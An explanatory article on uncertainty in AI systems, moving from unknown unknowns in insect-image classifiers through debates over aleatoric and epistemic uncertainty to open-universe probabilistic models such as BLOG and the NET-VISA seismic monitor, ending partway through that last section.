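# Uncertainty in AI systems: unknown unknowns, nondeterministic reasoning and stochastic inference

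## What kinds of uncertainty does an AI system face?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that diagnoses disease, steers a car or identifies species in photographs works from a model, a simplified description of the part of the world it deals with. The kind of uncertainty it faces depends on what that model contains. A diagnostic program may have a list of forty diseases and be unsure which of them a patient has. Researchers call this a known unknown, because the model represents the question and the program can reason about it. The patient may also have a disease that is not on the list. For that program, the disease is an unknown unknown, even if doctors know of it, because it is relevant but missing from the model.

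People often confuse two other problems with unknown unknowns. In the first, a model lists all the outcomes, but nobody can assign probabilities to them. In the second, the model specifies all the probabilities, but the exact answer would take too long to compute, so the program estimates it from random samples. People probably confuse the three because each leaves the user unsure of the answer, but they require different mathematics and go wrong in different ways.

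### Probability in brief

A probability distribution gives each possibility on a list a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Suppose a biologist has an insect larva that must be one of two similar stoneflies, *Calineuria* or *Doroneuria*, and that 70 percent of such larvae in the stream where she found it are *Calineuria*. (The figures are invented.) Her prior, the distribution she holds before looking closely, is 0.7 for *Calineuria* and 0.3 for *Doroneuria*. She then notices a dark band on the larva's back. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of that observation if the hypothesis is true. If 20 percent of *Calineuria* and 80 percent of *Doroneuria* have the band, the likelihoods are 0.2 and 0.8.

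Bayes' rule turns these into the posterior, the distribution that takes the observation into account. For a hypothesis h and data d:

P(h | d) = P(h) × P(d | h) / [sum of P(h′) × P(d | h′) over every hypothesis h′ on the list]

The product of prior and likelihood is 0.14 for *Calineuria* and 0.24 for *Doroneuria*, and the sum is 0.38. Dividing each product by the sum gives posteriors of about 0.37 for *Calineuria* and 0.63 for *Doroneuria*, so the band makes *Doroneuria* more probable even though *Calineuria* had the higher prior.

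Dividing by the sum makes the posterior add up to 1 however badly the hypotheses fit. Suppose the thing under the microscope is a scrap of leaf, with an outline that one *Calineuria* in a thousand would show and one *Doroneuria* in a hundred thousand. The products are now 0.0007 and 0.000003, and Bayes' rule gives *Calineuria* a probability of 99.6 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but the list of hypotheses doesn't include a leaf. The tiny sum, 0.000703, was a sign that neither hypothesis explains the picture, but it no longer shows after the division. Further observations do not help, because a hypothesis missing from the list in effect has a prior of zero, so its posterior stays at zero whatever the likelihood.

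### The stream-insect classifier

*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) describes a case from Oregon State University that is close to the leaf example. The United States Environmental Protection Agency surveys stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies in freshwater streams every year, because the mix of species helps show how healthy the water is. Field workers collect the insects with a kicknet, and specialists then identify each specimen to at least the genus level, which is slow work. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich and his colleagues trained an image classifier to do the identification. They photographed insects from 54 taxa (named groups such as species or genera), and the classifier did well on a separate set of test images. They then considered real net samples, which also contain leaves, twigs, worms and many insects outside the 54 taxa.

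The classifier had no output for "none of these" because the group had used discriminative training, which looks only for differences between the listed classes and so divides the space of all possible images into 54 regions. Every image, even one of a twig, falls into one of these regions. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, quotes Dietterich on the method's assumption that "the world consists of only, say, a thousand different kinds of objects."

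An obvious fix is to reject any image on which the classifier has low confidence. This rule can wrongly reject an insect that belongs to one of the 54 listed taxa or wrongly accept one that doesn't. A stricter threshold reduces wrongful acceptances but increases wrongful rejections, and the equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. The group tried this rule and got an equal error rate above 20 percent. At that threshold, the rule rejected about a fifth of the images of listed insects and let the classifier assign about a fifth of the unlisted insects to one of the 54 taxa.

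The effect on a survey depends on how many of the objects it collects don't belong to the list. Suppose it collects 1,000 objects, and the rule wrongly rejects 20 percent of those that belong and wrongly accepts 20 percent of those that don't. If 800 belong, the rule accepts 640 of them and 40 others, so about 6 percent of the accepted objects don't belong. If only 200 belong, it accepts 160 of them and 160 others, so half of the accepted objects don't belong, even though the error rates are the same.

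*Automated processing and identification of benthic invertebrate samples* (Lytle, Martínez-Muñoz and colleagues, 2010) reports a more detailed measurement for an earlier and smaller system. The researchers trained a classifier on nine stonefly taxa, then mixed in ten common invertebrates it had not been trained on. A separate probability model, rather than the classifier's confidence, estimated whether an image showed any of the nine taxa. Even so, the equal error rate was 20.6, 20.1 and 23.2 percent in three rounds of testing. Raising the threshold by 5 percent rejected 89.8 percent of the unfamiliar invertebrates, but also 38.9 percent of the stoneflies. Of the 240 images of unfamiliar invertebrates that were wrongly accepted, the classifier assigned 129 to just two of the nine taxa and only three to *Yoraperla*, which has a distinctive body shape. For a survey that depends on counts, such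 uneven errors are worse than random noise because they inflate the counts of particular taxa.

### Four levels of uncertainty

Which listed taxon does this photograph show? That is state uncertainty: the variable is in the model and only its value is open. Classifiers are good at it. When Lytle and colleagues left the strangers out, their system named 94.5 percent of images correctly. They also asked 26 students and faculty members to tell *Calineuria* from *Doroneuria* after a short training session, and these people managed 78.6 percent, while the system got more than 90 percent of both right. (The comparison flatters the machine a little. The pictures showed only the insects' backs, which hide many of the features taxonomists use.)

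Researchers surveying insects also need to know how many there are and whether two photographs show the same one. Uncertainty about whether they show the same insect is called identity uncertainty. Laboratories usually settle both questions before using a model. For *AquaMonitor*, Impiö, Rehsen and colleagues (2025) dropped 43,189 invertebrates from Finnish lakes one at a time through a small chamber of alcohol in front of two cameras, and collected about 2.7 million images, an average of 63 per specimen. Because each animal was photographed separately, the researchers could group its images and average the results, which raised one network's accuracy from 82.6 percent on single images to 87.0 percent. Without the grouping, a program would have to determine whether 63 images showed one insect or 63. Dividing the number of images by 63 would not give a reliable count, because heavier specimens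 fall faster and leave fewer images. Field surveys produce unsorted bulk samples, whereas most image-based methods rely on pictures of individual specimens, according to *A multi-modal dataset for insect biodiversity with imagery and DNA at the trap and individual level* (2025).

Even when the list is right and the insects are neatly separated, their proportions or the lighting can differ from those in training, which is called distribution shift. Impiö and colleagues trained their systems on specimens from 2021 and tested them on specimens from 2022, which came from a partly different set of lakes. Their best system correctly named 88.2 percent of specimens among the 85 taxa that appeared in both training and test. It scored 98.8 percent on a conventional benchmark that mixed the two years and included only the 42 best-represented taxa. The harder benchmark also included rare taxa, with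 fewer than five specimens in 63 of its classes, so the gap can't be attributed to the change of year alone. Macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights every taxon equally, fell from 0.95 on the conventional benchmark to 0.37 on the harder one, so the rare taxa probably account for much of the difficulty.

Finally, the specimen may belong to a kind that is not on the list. The 2022 samples contained 24 taxa absent from the training data. These made up over a fifth of the taxa in the test but only 72 of its 18,279 specimens. A system could misidentify all 72 and lose less than half a percentage point of overall accuracy, which is one reason high accuracy is weak evidence that a system handles unlisted kinds well.

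Methods for novelty detection, the task of deciding whether an input belongs to none of the trained kinds, have improved since the Oregon work, but they still make errors. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *CUBE* that an unlisted insect species often looks ordinary and may closely resemble a listed one. Their method reaches 94.9 percent accuracy on listed species. On photographs from a different source, with the threshold set so that 95 percent of one group (listed or unlisted) falls on the correct side, 16.1 percent of the other group falls on the wrong side. This figure is not comparable with the Oregon equal error rate, because the data and the measure both differ. The method is also trained with pictures of additional species that stand in for the unlisted ones. Scale has not removed the difficulty either. According to *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark for species discovery,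 vision-language models trained on images and text from across the internet still lean towards closed lists because they choose among a limited set of names supplied with the query.

### A border that moves

Taxonomists had named the 24 extra taxa in the Finnish samples under a microscope, but the classifier lacked them. Retraining it on both years would add them to its list, and doubt about them would then be ordinary state uncertainty. Lytle and colleagues proposed this routine for their own system, in which a specialist identifies the rejected specimens and the new taxa eventually enter the training set. Lighting likewise stops being an unknown unknown once somebody adds it to the model as a variable. Each addition turns an unknown unknown into a known unknown, but others always remain.

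Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, a conference talk, draws the situation as four nested regions:

- The **task** is the space of problems the system has to solve.
- The **modelled universe** is whatever its categories and features can represent.
- The **known universe** is everything its designer knows about.
- The **possible universe** is the further space of possibilities, presumably without limit.

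The mayfly *Baetis*, one of the ten unfamiliar taxa in the nine-taxon experiment, was in the designers' known universe but not in the modelled one. A species that no biologist has described is only in the possible universe. In a narrow system, the modelled universe is no bigger than the task. Supervised deep learning tends to have this effect because the network learns only the features it needs to separate the known classes. Dietterich thinks that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots, bring the modelled universe close to the known one, but warns that what they have learned may be unreliable. If he is right, the most common unknown unknowns, which are things the designers knew about but left out, should become rarer, though things that nobody knew about may not.

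Enlarging a model can make it less accurate, because every addition may introduce an error that inference can spread to other conclusions. Dietterich makes this point in the 2016 address but still recommends expansion, arguing that existing systems fail mainly because they model almost nothing.

The same address divides the history of AI into three periods. From 1958 to 1984 researchers worked on known knowns, such as theorem proving, checkers, chess and planning in small artificial worlds. The rules and the position determine the best move in chess, so a program is uncertain about it only because it has not finished computing. From about 1980, applications such as medical diagnosis brought in known unknowns. The standard method became listing the uncertain variables, defining a joint probability distribution over them (one distribution covering every combination of their values) and updating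 it on observations by Bayes' rule. Dietterich believed that a third period, of unknown unknowns, had just begun, in which systems must behave acceptably when they encounter things their models leave out.

Dietterich gives two reasons for not building a complete model. One is that it is impossible, because of obstacles that AI researchers named long ago. The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the preconditions of an action. For example, a car needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts to start, but there must also be no potato in the tailpipe. The ramification problem is that nobody can list all the consequences of an action.

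His other reason is the amount of data required. As a rough summary of learning theory, he writes that the error rate is proportional to model complexity divided by the amount of training data, so doubling the complexity takes twice the data to keep the error rate the same. In his talk, he describes collecting 100 specimens for each of the 54 taxa and puts the number of freshwater insect species in the world at about 76,000. Collecting 100 of each would take 7.6 million specimens. Many species are too rare for that. In the Finnish monitoring data, 22 classes had only one example.

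The argument about data is the weaker of the two because it concerns the effort of collecting data, which falls over time. For a model trained on a large part of the internet, much of that work is already done. More data does not reduce the qualification and ramification problems in the same way, because it lengthens the list of preconditions without ever showing that the list is complete.

### Three research challenges

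The table lists unknown unknowns alongside the two problems that people confuse with them. Nondeterministic reasoning means reasoning over a set of possible outcomes or distributions without assigning probabilities to its members. Stochastic inference means using random samples to compute an approximate answer.

| Challenge | What is missing | Form of the answer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
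| Unknown unknowns | A kind of thing, an object or a mechanism that the model leaves out | A warning that the model does not apply, or a larger model | A confident answer from the old list |
| Nondeterministic reasoning | Probabilities for outcomes that the model does list | A range of values, or an action that holds up in the worst case | A range too wide to use, or excessive caution |
| Stochastic inference | The computing time for an exact answer | An estimate with a sampling error | An estimate that looks settled although the samples missed something important |

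The methods appear close together in the literature. Dietterich's address discusses two of them under the heading of robust inference: credal networks, which calculate with a whole set of admissible distributions (a credal set), and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws random samples from a posterior too complicated to compute exactly. The address also illustrates the excessive caution in the table. If a planner prepares for an imaginary adversary who may pick the worst value of every uncertain quantity, the plan is often very poor, so researchers give the adversary a limited budget.

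A small calculation shows how the three differ. Suppose that 30 percent of the insects in a stream are mayflies, and that a net catches ten insects at random. The chance that it catches no mayflies is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 2.8 percent. The randomness in this example is in the world, and researchers would call the uncertainty aleatoric, as opposed to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. The calculation itself is deterministic and gives the same 2.8 percent every time.

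Now suppose the biologist knows only that the share of mayflies is between 20 and 40 percent, and has no reason to prefer one value to another. The chance of a net without mayflies is then between 0.6 percent (if the share is 40 percent) and 10.7 percent (if it is 20 percent). In nondeterministic reasoning, she leaves the answer as a range, because averaging the two ends would mean inventing a probability for each share.

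If the share is again known to be 30 percent, a computer can simulate 1,000 nets instead of doing the multiplication. About 28 of them will have no mayflies, give or take five, so one run may give 2.5 percent and the next 3.3 percent because the method itself is random. Simulating a hundred times as many nets would make this error ten times smaller, but it would not make the streams any more predictable. It also would not narrow the biologist's range of 0.6 to 10.7 percent, which comes from not knowing the share. And if the real net also brings up worms, which the simulation cannot draw, no number of runs will produce one.

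## Can uncertainty be split into the reducible and the irreducible?

The biologist with the net could count more insects to learn what share are mayflies, but this would not let her predict which ten she will catch next. Researchers therefore often describe epistemic uncertainty, such as her doubt about the share, as reducible, and aleatoric uncertainty, such as the chance in what she catches, as irreducible. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) surveyed attempts to make the distinction precise and became a standard reference.

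The split is appealing in practice because it seems to show where to spend money. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) explains that further data will not help if a classifier's uncertainty is mainly aleatoric, whereas epistemic uncertainty calls for more data or a better model. Some systems apply this automatically by asking a specialist to label the examples with the highest epistemic uncertainty.

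### Entropy and disagreement

The usual measure starts from entropy, which is a number for how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. If a classifier gives one stonefly a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy is about 0.08 bits.

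A single prediction cannot show which kind of uncertainty lies behind it. A network that gives *Calineuria* and *Doroneuria* 0.5 each may have had thousands of training photographs in which the two look alike, or hardly any photographs at all. Researchers therefore compare several models that all fit the training data. They can draw these from a posterior over the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. More often they train an ensemble, which means training the same kind of network several times on the same data from different random starting points. The system's prediction is the average of the models' predictions, and the following equation always holds:

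entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information

The mutual information between the prediction and the parameters is the average number of bits someone would gain about the label by learning which model was right. It is zero when the models agree and grows as they disagree. The left side of the equation is the total uncertainty, the average entropy counts as aleatoric, and the mutual information counts as epistemic. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) traces this reading to Yarin Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis.

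Here are three cases with two equally weighted models and two classes:

| Photograph | Model A's probability of *Calineuria* | Model B's probability of *Calineuria* | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blurred stonefly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| An unusual stonefly | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| A twig | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

For both stoneflies the average prediction is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model predicts about 0.5 for the blurred one. For the unusual one, each model predicts close to 0 or 1, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the models.

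The twig gets the same numbers as a clear photograph of *Calineuria*. In machine learning, "the model" usually means the trained network or the class of networks it belongs to, according to *Machine Learning* (2025), so epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty about the network's parameters. These networks have no output for twigs, whatever their parameters. The members of an ensemble may disagree about a twig, but the equation doesn't require them to.

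Mutual information can give surprising results even for listed outcomes. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin and treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The total uncertainty about a toss is 1 bit, of which only 0.28 counts as epistemic. If they know instead that the coin has either two heads or two tails, with each equally likely, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic. Wimmer and colleagues objected in 2023 that complete ignorance should get the highest score. Alamri and colleagues reply that mutual information measures how far the models lie from their average, and that coins with two heads or two tails lie as far from it as possible. The reply is mathematically sound, but it implies that mutual information doesn't measure ignorance in the everyday sense.

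### Shared mistakes

Several papers in 2025 and 2026 questioned the split. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) argues that two categories are too few for the quantities researchers want to tell apart. Other researchers have examined what the standard estimates measure.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, begin with bias, the error that remains after averaging over many training runs and datasets. A network that predicts a quantity often has two outputs, a best guess and a variance for the noise around it. Training fits the variance to the squared errors on the training data, which include the network's mistakes as well as the real noise. Suppose the noise has a variance of 0.01 and the guess is off by 0.5. The learned variance is then 0.01 + 0.25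 = 0.26, and the system reports all of it as noise, so the aleatoric estimate is too high. If the other networks in the ensemble make the same mistake, their predictions agree, and the epistemic estimate is too low.

To test this, they generated data from a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and flattens out on the right, where there is a lot. A good method should report mainly epistemic uncertainty on the left. The ensemble failed to learn the oscillations there and reported noise where there was almost none, while its members' predictions differed little. They found the same pattern in a real dataset and with other methods. Alamri and colleagues report that Wizgall and colleagues (2026) also found that standard estimates respond only weakly to bias, in tests on artificial targets for which the correct uncertainties can be calculated.

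Alamri and colleagues accept the finding but do not regard it as a failure. They draw outcomes from each model and penalise the model for outcomes that are improbable in reality. The average penalty is the sum of an aleatoric term, an epistemic term and a bias, which compares the average prediction with the truth. If "neither" becomes a third possible outcome in the twig example, the bias is infinite, because the models give a probability of 0.99 to something impossible. Nobody can calculate the bias without knowing the truth, so Alamri and colleagues treat it as a check against reality and leave it out of the uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues count it as epistemic because a better model would remove it. The disagreement is mostly about how to classify the bias. On either account, the reported aleatoric and epistemic estimates do not show it to the user. Jiménez and colleagues advise treating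 an epistemic estimate as a lower bound, which seems right for the kind of shared error they studied.

### When more data does not help

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a small example to dispute the description of epistemic uncertainty as "reducible". Somebody tosses a fair coin and hides the result. At a north site, each label is a fresh coin toss, independent of the hidden one. At a south site, every label equals the hidden result. All the training data come from the north, and the task is to predict a label in the south.

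The uncertainty is 1 bit. Anyone who knew the hidden coin would know the answer, so the mutual information is also 1 bit and the aleatoric part is zero. A single label from the south would remove the uncertainty, but a million more from the north would not reduce it. Young's main theorem follows directly from this example. It states that nobody can consistently define epistemic uncertainty as both the mutual information and the part that disappears with more training data, since the two definitions give opposite results here. Young therefore divides uncertainty into the aleatoric part, the part that more of the same data can remove, and the part that only data from elsewhere can remove.

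The proof is correct, but it applies only if none of the training data comes from the south. If one label in a thousand came from there, an average of 0.90 bits of uncertainty would remain after 100 labels, 0.37 bits after 1,000, and less than 0.01 bits after 5,000. The uncertainty would then be reducible in the ordinary sense, but only slowly, and whether that helps would depend on the budget. Young also admits that few researchers would defend the literal definition, but objects that their systems rely on it anyway, for example when a program responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the same source.

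New data can move uncertainty from one category to the other. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and we want to predict the second. Knowing the first coin wouldn't help, so the whole bit of uncertainty is aleatoric. A sensor then reports that the coins match. Knowing the first coin would now reveal the second, so the same bit counts as epistemic, even though someone who has seen only the sensor's report can't predict the second coin any better than before.

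### What ensembles measure

Young also tested ensembles on a noisy version of the two sites, in which a southern label matches the hidden coin nine times in ten. The true mutual information is 0.53 bits. Among eight small networks, the measured disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits after 3,000 times as much training. The best possible prediction from northern data is 0.5, so every network learned to give that. The uncertainty therefore looks entirely aleatoric, like that of the blurred stonefly in the table.

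The opposite error also occurs. In simple linear models with more parameters than data points, Young found that the amount of disagreement depended on the scale of the random starting weights, which the programmer chooses. The disagreement matched the correct value only when that scale happened to be right.

Jiménez and colleagues describe a related gap. The networks in an ensemble usually share one dataset, so their disagreement reflects the random start of training but not which examples happened to be collected. To estimate both effects, the researchers generated 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. These 200 networks varied more than an ordinary ensemble of ten had indicated. These were all small systems built to expose the problem. They show that disagreement can be a poor guide to epistemic uncertainty, but not how poor it is in a large image classifier.

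*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a way to check whether the spread of an ensemble's predictions is right. Suppose that, for a group of photographs, one network gives *Calineuria* a probability of 0.6 and another gives 0.8. The average is 0.7 and the variance is 0.01. If 70 percent of the photographs do show *Calineuria*, the average squared distance between the networks' predictions and the true rate is also 0.01, and the ensemble passes. If only half of them do, the distance is 0.05, and the networks disagreed too little. Hoarau presents this test as a complement to the argument about bias, because nobody can measure the bias for each photograph, but the reported spread can be tested on groups of them. The test requires labelled examples, so it can't check the spread for twigs unless those examples include some.

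### The case for keeping the split

Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier (2026) defend the distinction in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*. Alamri and colleagues report that the four consider the dichotomy still valid and blame the difficulties on the current mathematics. Two of the four also contributed to *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (Sale, Bülte and colleagues, 2026), which defines the two kinds of uncertainty by their source, as randomness in a process or ignorance about it. Young's theorem does not undermine this sort of definition, because the definition implies nothing about the effect of more training data.

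The split is easiest to defend when it is defined relative to a particular model and a particular set of obtainable information. The aleatoric part is then the uncertainty that would remain if somebody had all of that information. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) reports a similar view, that the terms are unambiguous within a model but uncertainty that is aleatoric in one model may be epistemic in another.

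If a program's only information is that 70 percent of the stonefly larvae in a stream are *Calineuria*, its uncertainty about the next one is 0.88 bits. Counting more larvae will not lower this, so it is aleatoric. If the program is also given whether the larva has a dark band, then with the same invented figures as before, the uncertainty falls to 0.65 bits on average (it rises to 0.95 for a larva with the band and falls to 0.46 for one without). Measuring another feature has removed some of the "irreducible" uncertainty, a possibility that *JUCAL* (2026) also points out. But with more features, the same number of examples covers the possible combinations more thinly, so epistemic uncertainty tends to rise.

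On this reading, the split is consistent with Young's example. The bit is reducible if the obtainable information includes labels from the south, and irreducible if it consists only of more labels from the north. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction, and the three-way division is one way to express this reading. The critics are still right about practice, because a survey team cannot tell from a single epistemic number whether to collect more insects from the same streams or go to different ones.

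### Where the four levels come in

The four levels of uncertainty concern what a model leaves out, while the split between reducible and irreducible concerns what information would remove the doubt. State uncertainty can be irreducible, as when two listed species look identical from above, or reducible, as when the training set contains only three pictures of one of them. Doubt about whether two photographs show the same insect may be irreducible from the photographs alone but disappear if the laboratory photographs each specimen separately. Distribution shift can resemble the problem of the two sites, where more data from the old source does not help.

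Uncertainty about an unlisted species is epistemic in the everyday sense, since a specialist could name it. The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty can still be zero, because every model being compared has the same list. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) therefore adds a third category, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether the variables and categories are adequate. Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando, in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, also want uncertainty about the domain reported alongside the other two. A separate category is useful only if somebody can estimate it from something other than the models' predictions, because those predictions are the same for the twig as for a clear photograph of *Calineuria*.

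## How can a program reason about objects it has not been told exist?

The software in the Finnish monitoring project didn't have to count the animals, because the laboratory had photographed each one separately. Many other systems have to infer how many objects produced their data, such as how many aircraft caused the blips on a radar or how many earthquakes caused the shaking a seismometer recorded. In *Unifying Logic and Probability*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that objects in the real world rarely come with labels and that nobody supplies a list of them in advance. He reviews models in which an object's existence is uncertain, just like its colour or position. These models are easiest to understand as computer programs.

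### Programs that generate worlds

A probabilistic program makes random choices. Each way the choices could turn out is a possible world, a complete way things could be as far as the model can describe. The probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of the choices that lead to it. When the user enters an observation, the software discards every world that conflicts with that observation and rescales the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule again, with whole worlds as the hypotheses.

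One of Russell's examples is a program that rolls three dice. Suppose we learn that they add up to 13 and want the probability that the second die is even. There are 216 possible worlds, all equally probable. The dice add up to 13 in 21 of them, and the second die is even in 12 of those, so the probability is 12/21, or about 57 percent.

In *Probabilistic Programming Concepts*, De Raedt and Kimmig (2013) work through a program about a house with an alarm. A burglary has a probability of 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, and either one sets off the alarm. Mary hears an alarm with probability 0.7 and John with probability 0.4, and anyone who hears it calls. These four choices give 16 worlds. Mary calls in six of them, which have a total probability of 0.196, and the ones with a burglary account for 0.07 of that. A call from Mary therefore raises the probability of a burglary from 0.1 to 0.07/0.196,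 or about 0.36. If the radio then reports an earthquake, the remaining worlds have a total probability of 0.14, the ones with a burglary account for 0.014 of that, and the probability of a burglary falls back to 0.1. This drop follows from adding up the worlds, without a separate rule that an earthquake makes a burglary a less likely reason for the call.

This program has one house and two neighbours who might call. If a third neighbour called, none of the 16 worlds would include that call.

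### How many children does Bill have?

Russell explains the difference between a closed and an open universe with a question. Suppose a system stores two facts, that William's father is Bill and that Junior's father is Bill. How many children does Bill have?

An ordinary database gives the answer two because of two assumptions. The unique names assumption is that different names refer to different objects. The domain closure assumption is that only the named objects exist. Without unique names, "Junior" might be what the family calls William, so Bill could have one child or two. Without domain closure, he could have other children whom nobody has mentioned, so he has at least two. With neither assumption, we can conclude only that he has at least one.

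In a closed-universe model, which makes both assumptions, every possible world contains the same objects. An open-universe model is a probability model whose worlds can differ in which objects exist. Closed universes work well when somebody maintains the list of objects, as a company does with its payroll, but badly when the names come from messy data. According to Russell, the citation database CiteSeer listed more than 120 distinct books by him and his co-author Peter Norvig in 2002, because it extracted its records from reference lists full of errors and variations. *Nonparametric Bayesian Logic* (Carbonetto, Kisyński and colleagues, 2012) gives an example of one researcher with two names, "J.F.G. de Freitas" and "Nando de Freitas", and of two people who share the name "David Lowe", one in computer vision and one in quantum field theory.

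A program using logic alone can conclude only that Bill has at least one child. A more useful answer would give a probability for each possible number of children, which requires a way to define probabilities over worlds with different numbers of objects.

### The BLOG language

Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2007), in *BLOG*, describe a language for this purpose, whose name is short for Bayesian logic. A BLOG model has two main kinds of statement. A number statement gives the probabilities for how many objects of some type exist. A dependency statement gives the probabilities for a property of an object, which may depend on other properties. Russell illustrates both with a larger version of the alarm example, in which the number of houses is unknown:

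| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| #Region ~ UniformInt(1, 3) | There are one, two or three geological fault regions, with equal probability |
| #House(FaultRegion = r) ~ UniformInt(0, 4) | Each region has between zero and four houses, with equal probability |
| Earthquake(r) ~ Bernoulli(0.002) | Each region has an earthquake with probability 0.002 |
| Burglary(h) ~ Bernoulli(0.003) | Each house has a burglary with probability 0.003 |
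| Alarm(h) ~ a table of four probabilities | The alarm sounds with probability 0.9 after both, 0.8 after a burglary alone, 0.4 after an earthquake alone and 0.01 after neither |

The first two rows are number statements and the other three are dependency statements. The software generates a world by picking a number of regions, then a number of houses for each region, and then the earthquakes, burglaries and alarms.

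FaultRegion is an origin function, which links each house to the region that produced it. The model therefore identifies a house as, for example, "the third house in the second region" rather than just "house 7". This ensures that the software can generate each world in only one way, so the world's probability is a single product of probabilities. Otherwise, the software would have to find every sequence of choices that leads to the same world and add up their probabilities.

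The number of worlds with a probability above zero is 317,680,374. Each house has four possible states, because it may or may not have a burglary and its alarm may or may not sound. A region with n houses therefore has 4ⁿ combinations, and summing over zero to four houses gives 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341. Each region may or may not have an earthquake, which doubles this to 682. With one, two or three regions, the total is 682 + 682² + 682³ = 317,680,374. If we knew that there were two regions, one with two houses and the other with three, there would be only 4,096 worlds.

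Suppose a world has two regions with one house in each, no earthquakes, and a burglary only in the second house. The probability of these choices is 1/3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.998 × 0.998 × 0.997 × 0.003, or about 0.00004. If the alarm sounds only in the burgled house, we also multiply by 0.8 and 0.99, which gives about 0.00003.

A number statement doesn't need an upper limit. It can use a Poisson distribution, which gives every whole number some probability, so there are infinitely many worlds. Milch and colleagues report that a BLOG model still defines exactly one probability distribution if it meets certain conditions that rule out circular dependencies. Other ways of combining logic with probability have had trouble with unknown numbers of objects. Markov logic networks, for example, attach weights to logical rules, but Russell notes that weights learned with one number of objects don't carry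 over to another, and that adding irrelevant objects can change a prediction by any amount.

### An urn with an unknown number of balls

A smaller example can be worked out in full. An urn contains one, two or three balls, with equal probability, and each ball is blue with probability 1/2. Somebody draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again. Both draws are blue. How many balls are in the urn?

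Two draws are both blue with probability 1/2 if they picked the same ball and 1/4 if they picked different balls. With n balls, the chance of picking the same one twice is 1/n, so for two balls the probability of seeing blue twice is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8.

| Balls | Prior | Chance of the same ball twice | Probability of two blue draws | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
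| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 12/72 | 12/29 (41%) |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 9/72 | 9/29 (31%) |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 8/72 | 8/29 (28%) |

The products add up to 29/72, and dividing each product by this sum gives the posterior. Two matching draws make a small urn more probable, because draws from an urn with only one ball always match.

The same calculation gives the probability that the two draws were the same ball, which is a case of identity uncertainty. Before the colours are seen, this probability is the average of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, or 11/18 (61 percent). The probability that the draws were the same ball and that it was blue is half of this, or 22/72. Dividing by 29/72, the probability that both draws were blue, gives 22/29, or 76 percent. A database that treated each draw as a new object would record two blue balls.

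If the draws had been blue and green instead, they would have to be different balls. The urn would then contain two balls with probability 3/7 or three with probability 4/7. The model can therefore infer that a second ball exists without being told.

More draws don't always settle how many balls there are. If every draw is blue, the posterior approaches 4/7 for one ball, 2/7 for two and 1/7 for three as the draws continue. It goes no further because three blue balls produce the same results as one. A scratch on one of the balls would help more than further draws, because it would distinguish that ball from any others.

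Matching citations to papers is much like the urn problem. The papers are the balls, each citation is a draw, and a spelling mistake is like misreading a ball's colour. Russell describes an open-universe model for this task whose error rate was between a third and a half of CiteSeer's on four standard test sets. The model was more accurate for papers with many citations, since all of them had to fit the same title and authors.

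### Listening for nuclear tests

The most substantial application of these ideas is a system for detecting nuclear explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all such explosions, and its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations. The stations send their measurements to a data centre there, where software records an "arrival" whenever ground shaking at a station rises well above its recent average. A second program then has to determine which arrivals came from the same earthquake or explosion.

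Detecting seismic events is difficult because the network records many thousands of arrivals a day, and up to 90 percent of them are false. *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) reports that the program then in use missed nearly a third of the events in the relevant range of magnitudes, and that about half of the events it reported were spurious. A large team of analysts corrected its output. The paper proposes replacing the program with NET-VISA, an open-universe model in which the unknown objects are seismic events.

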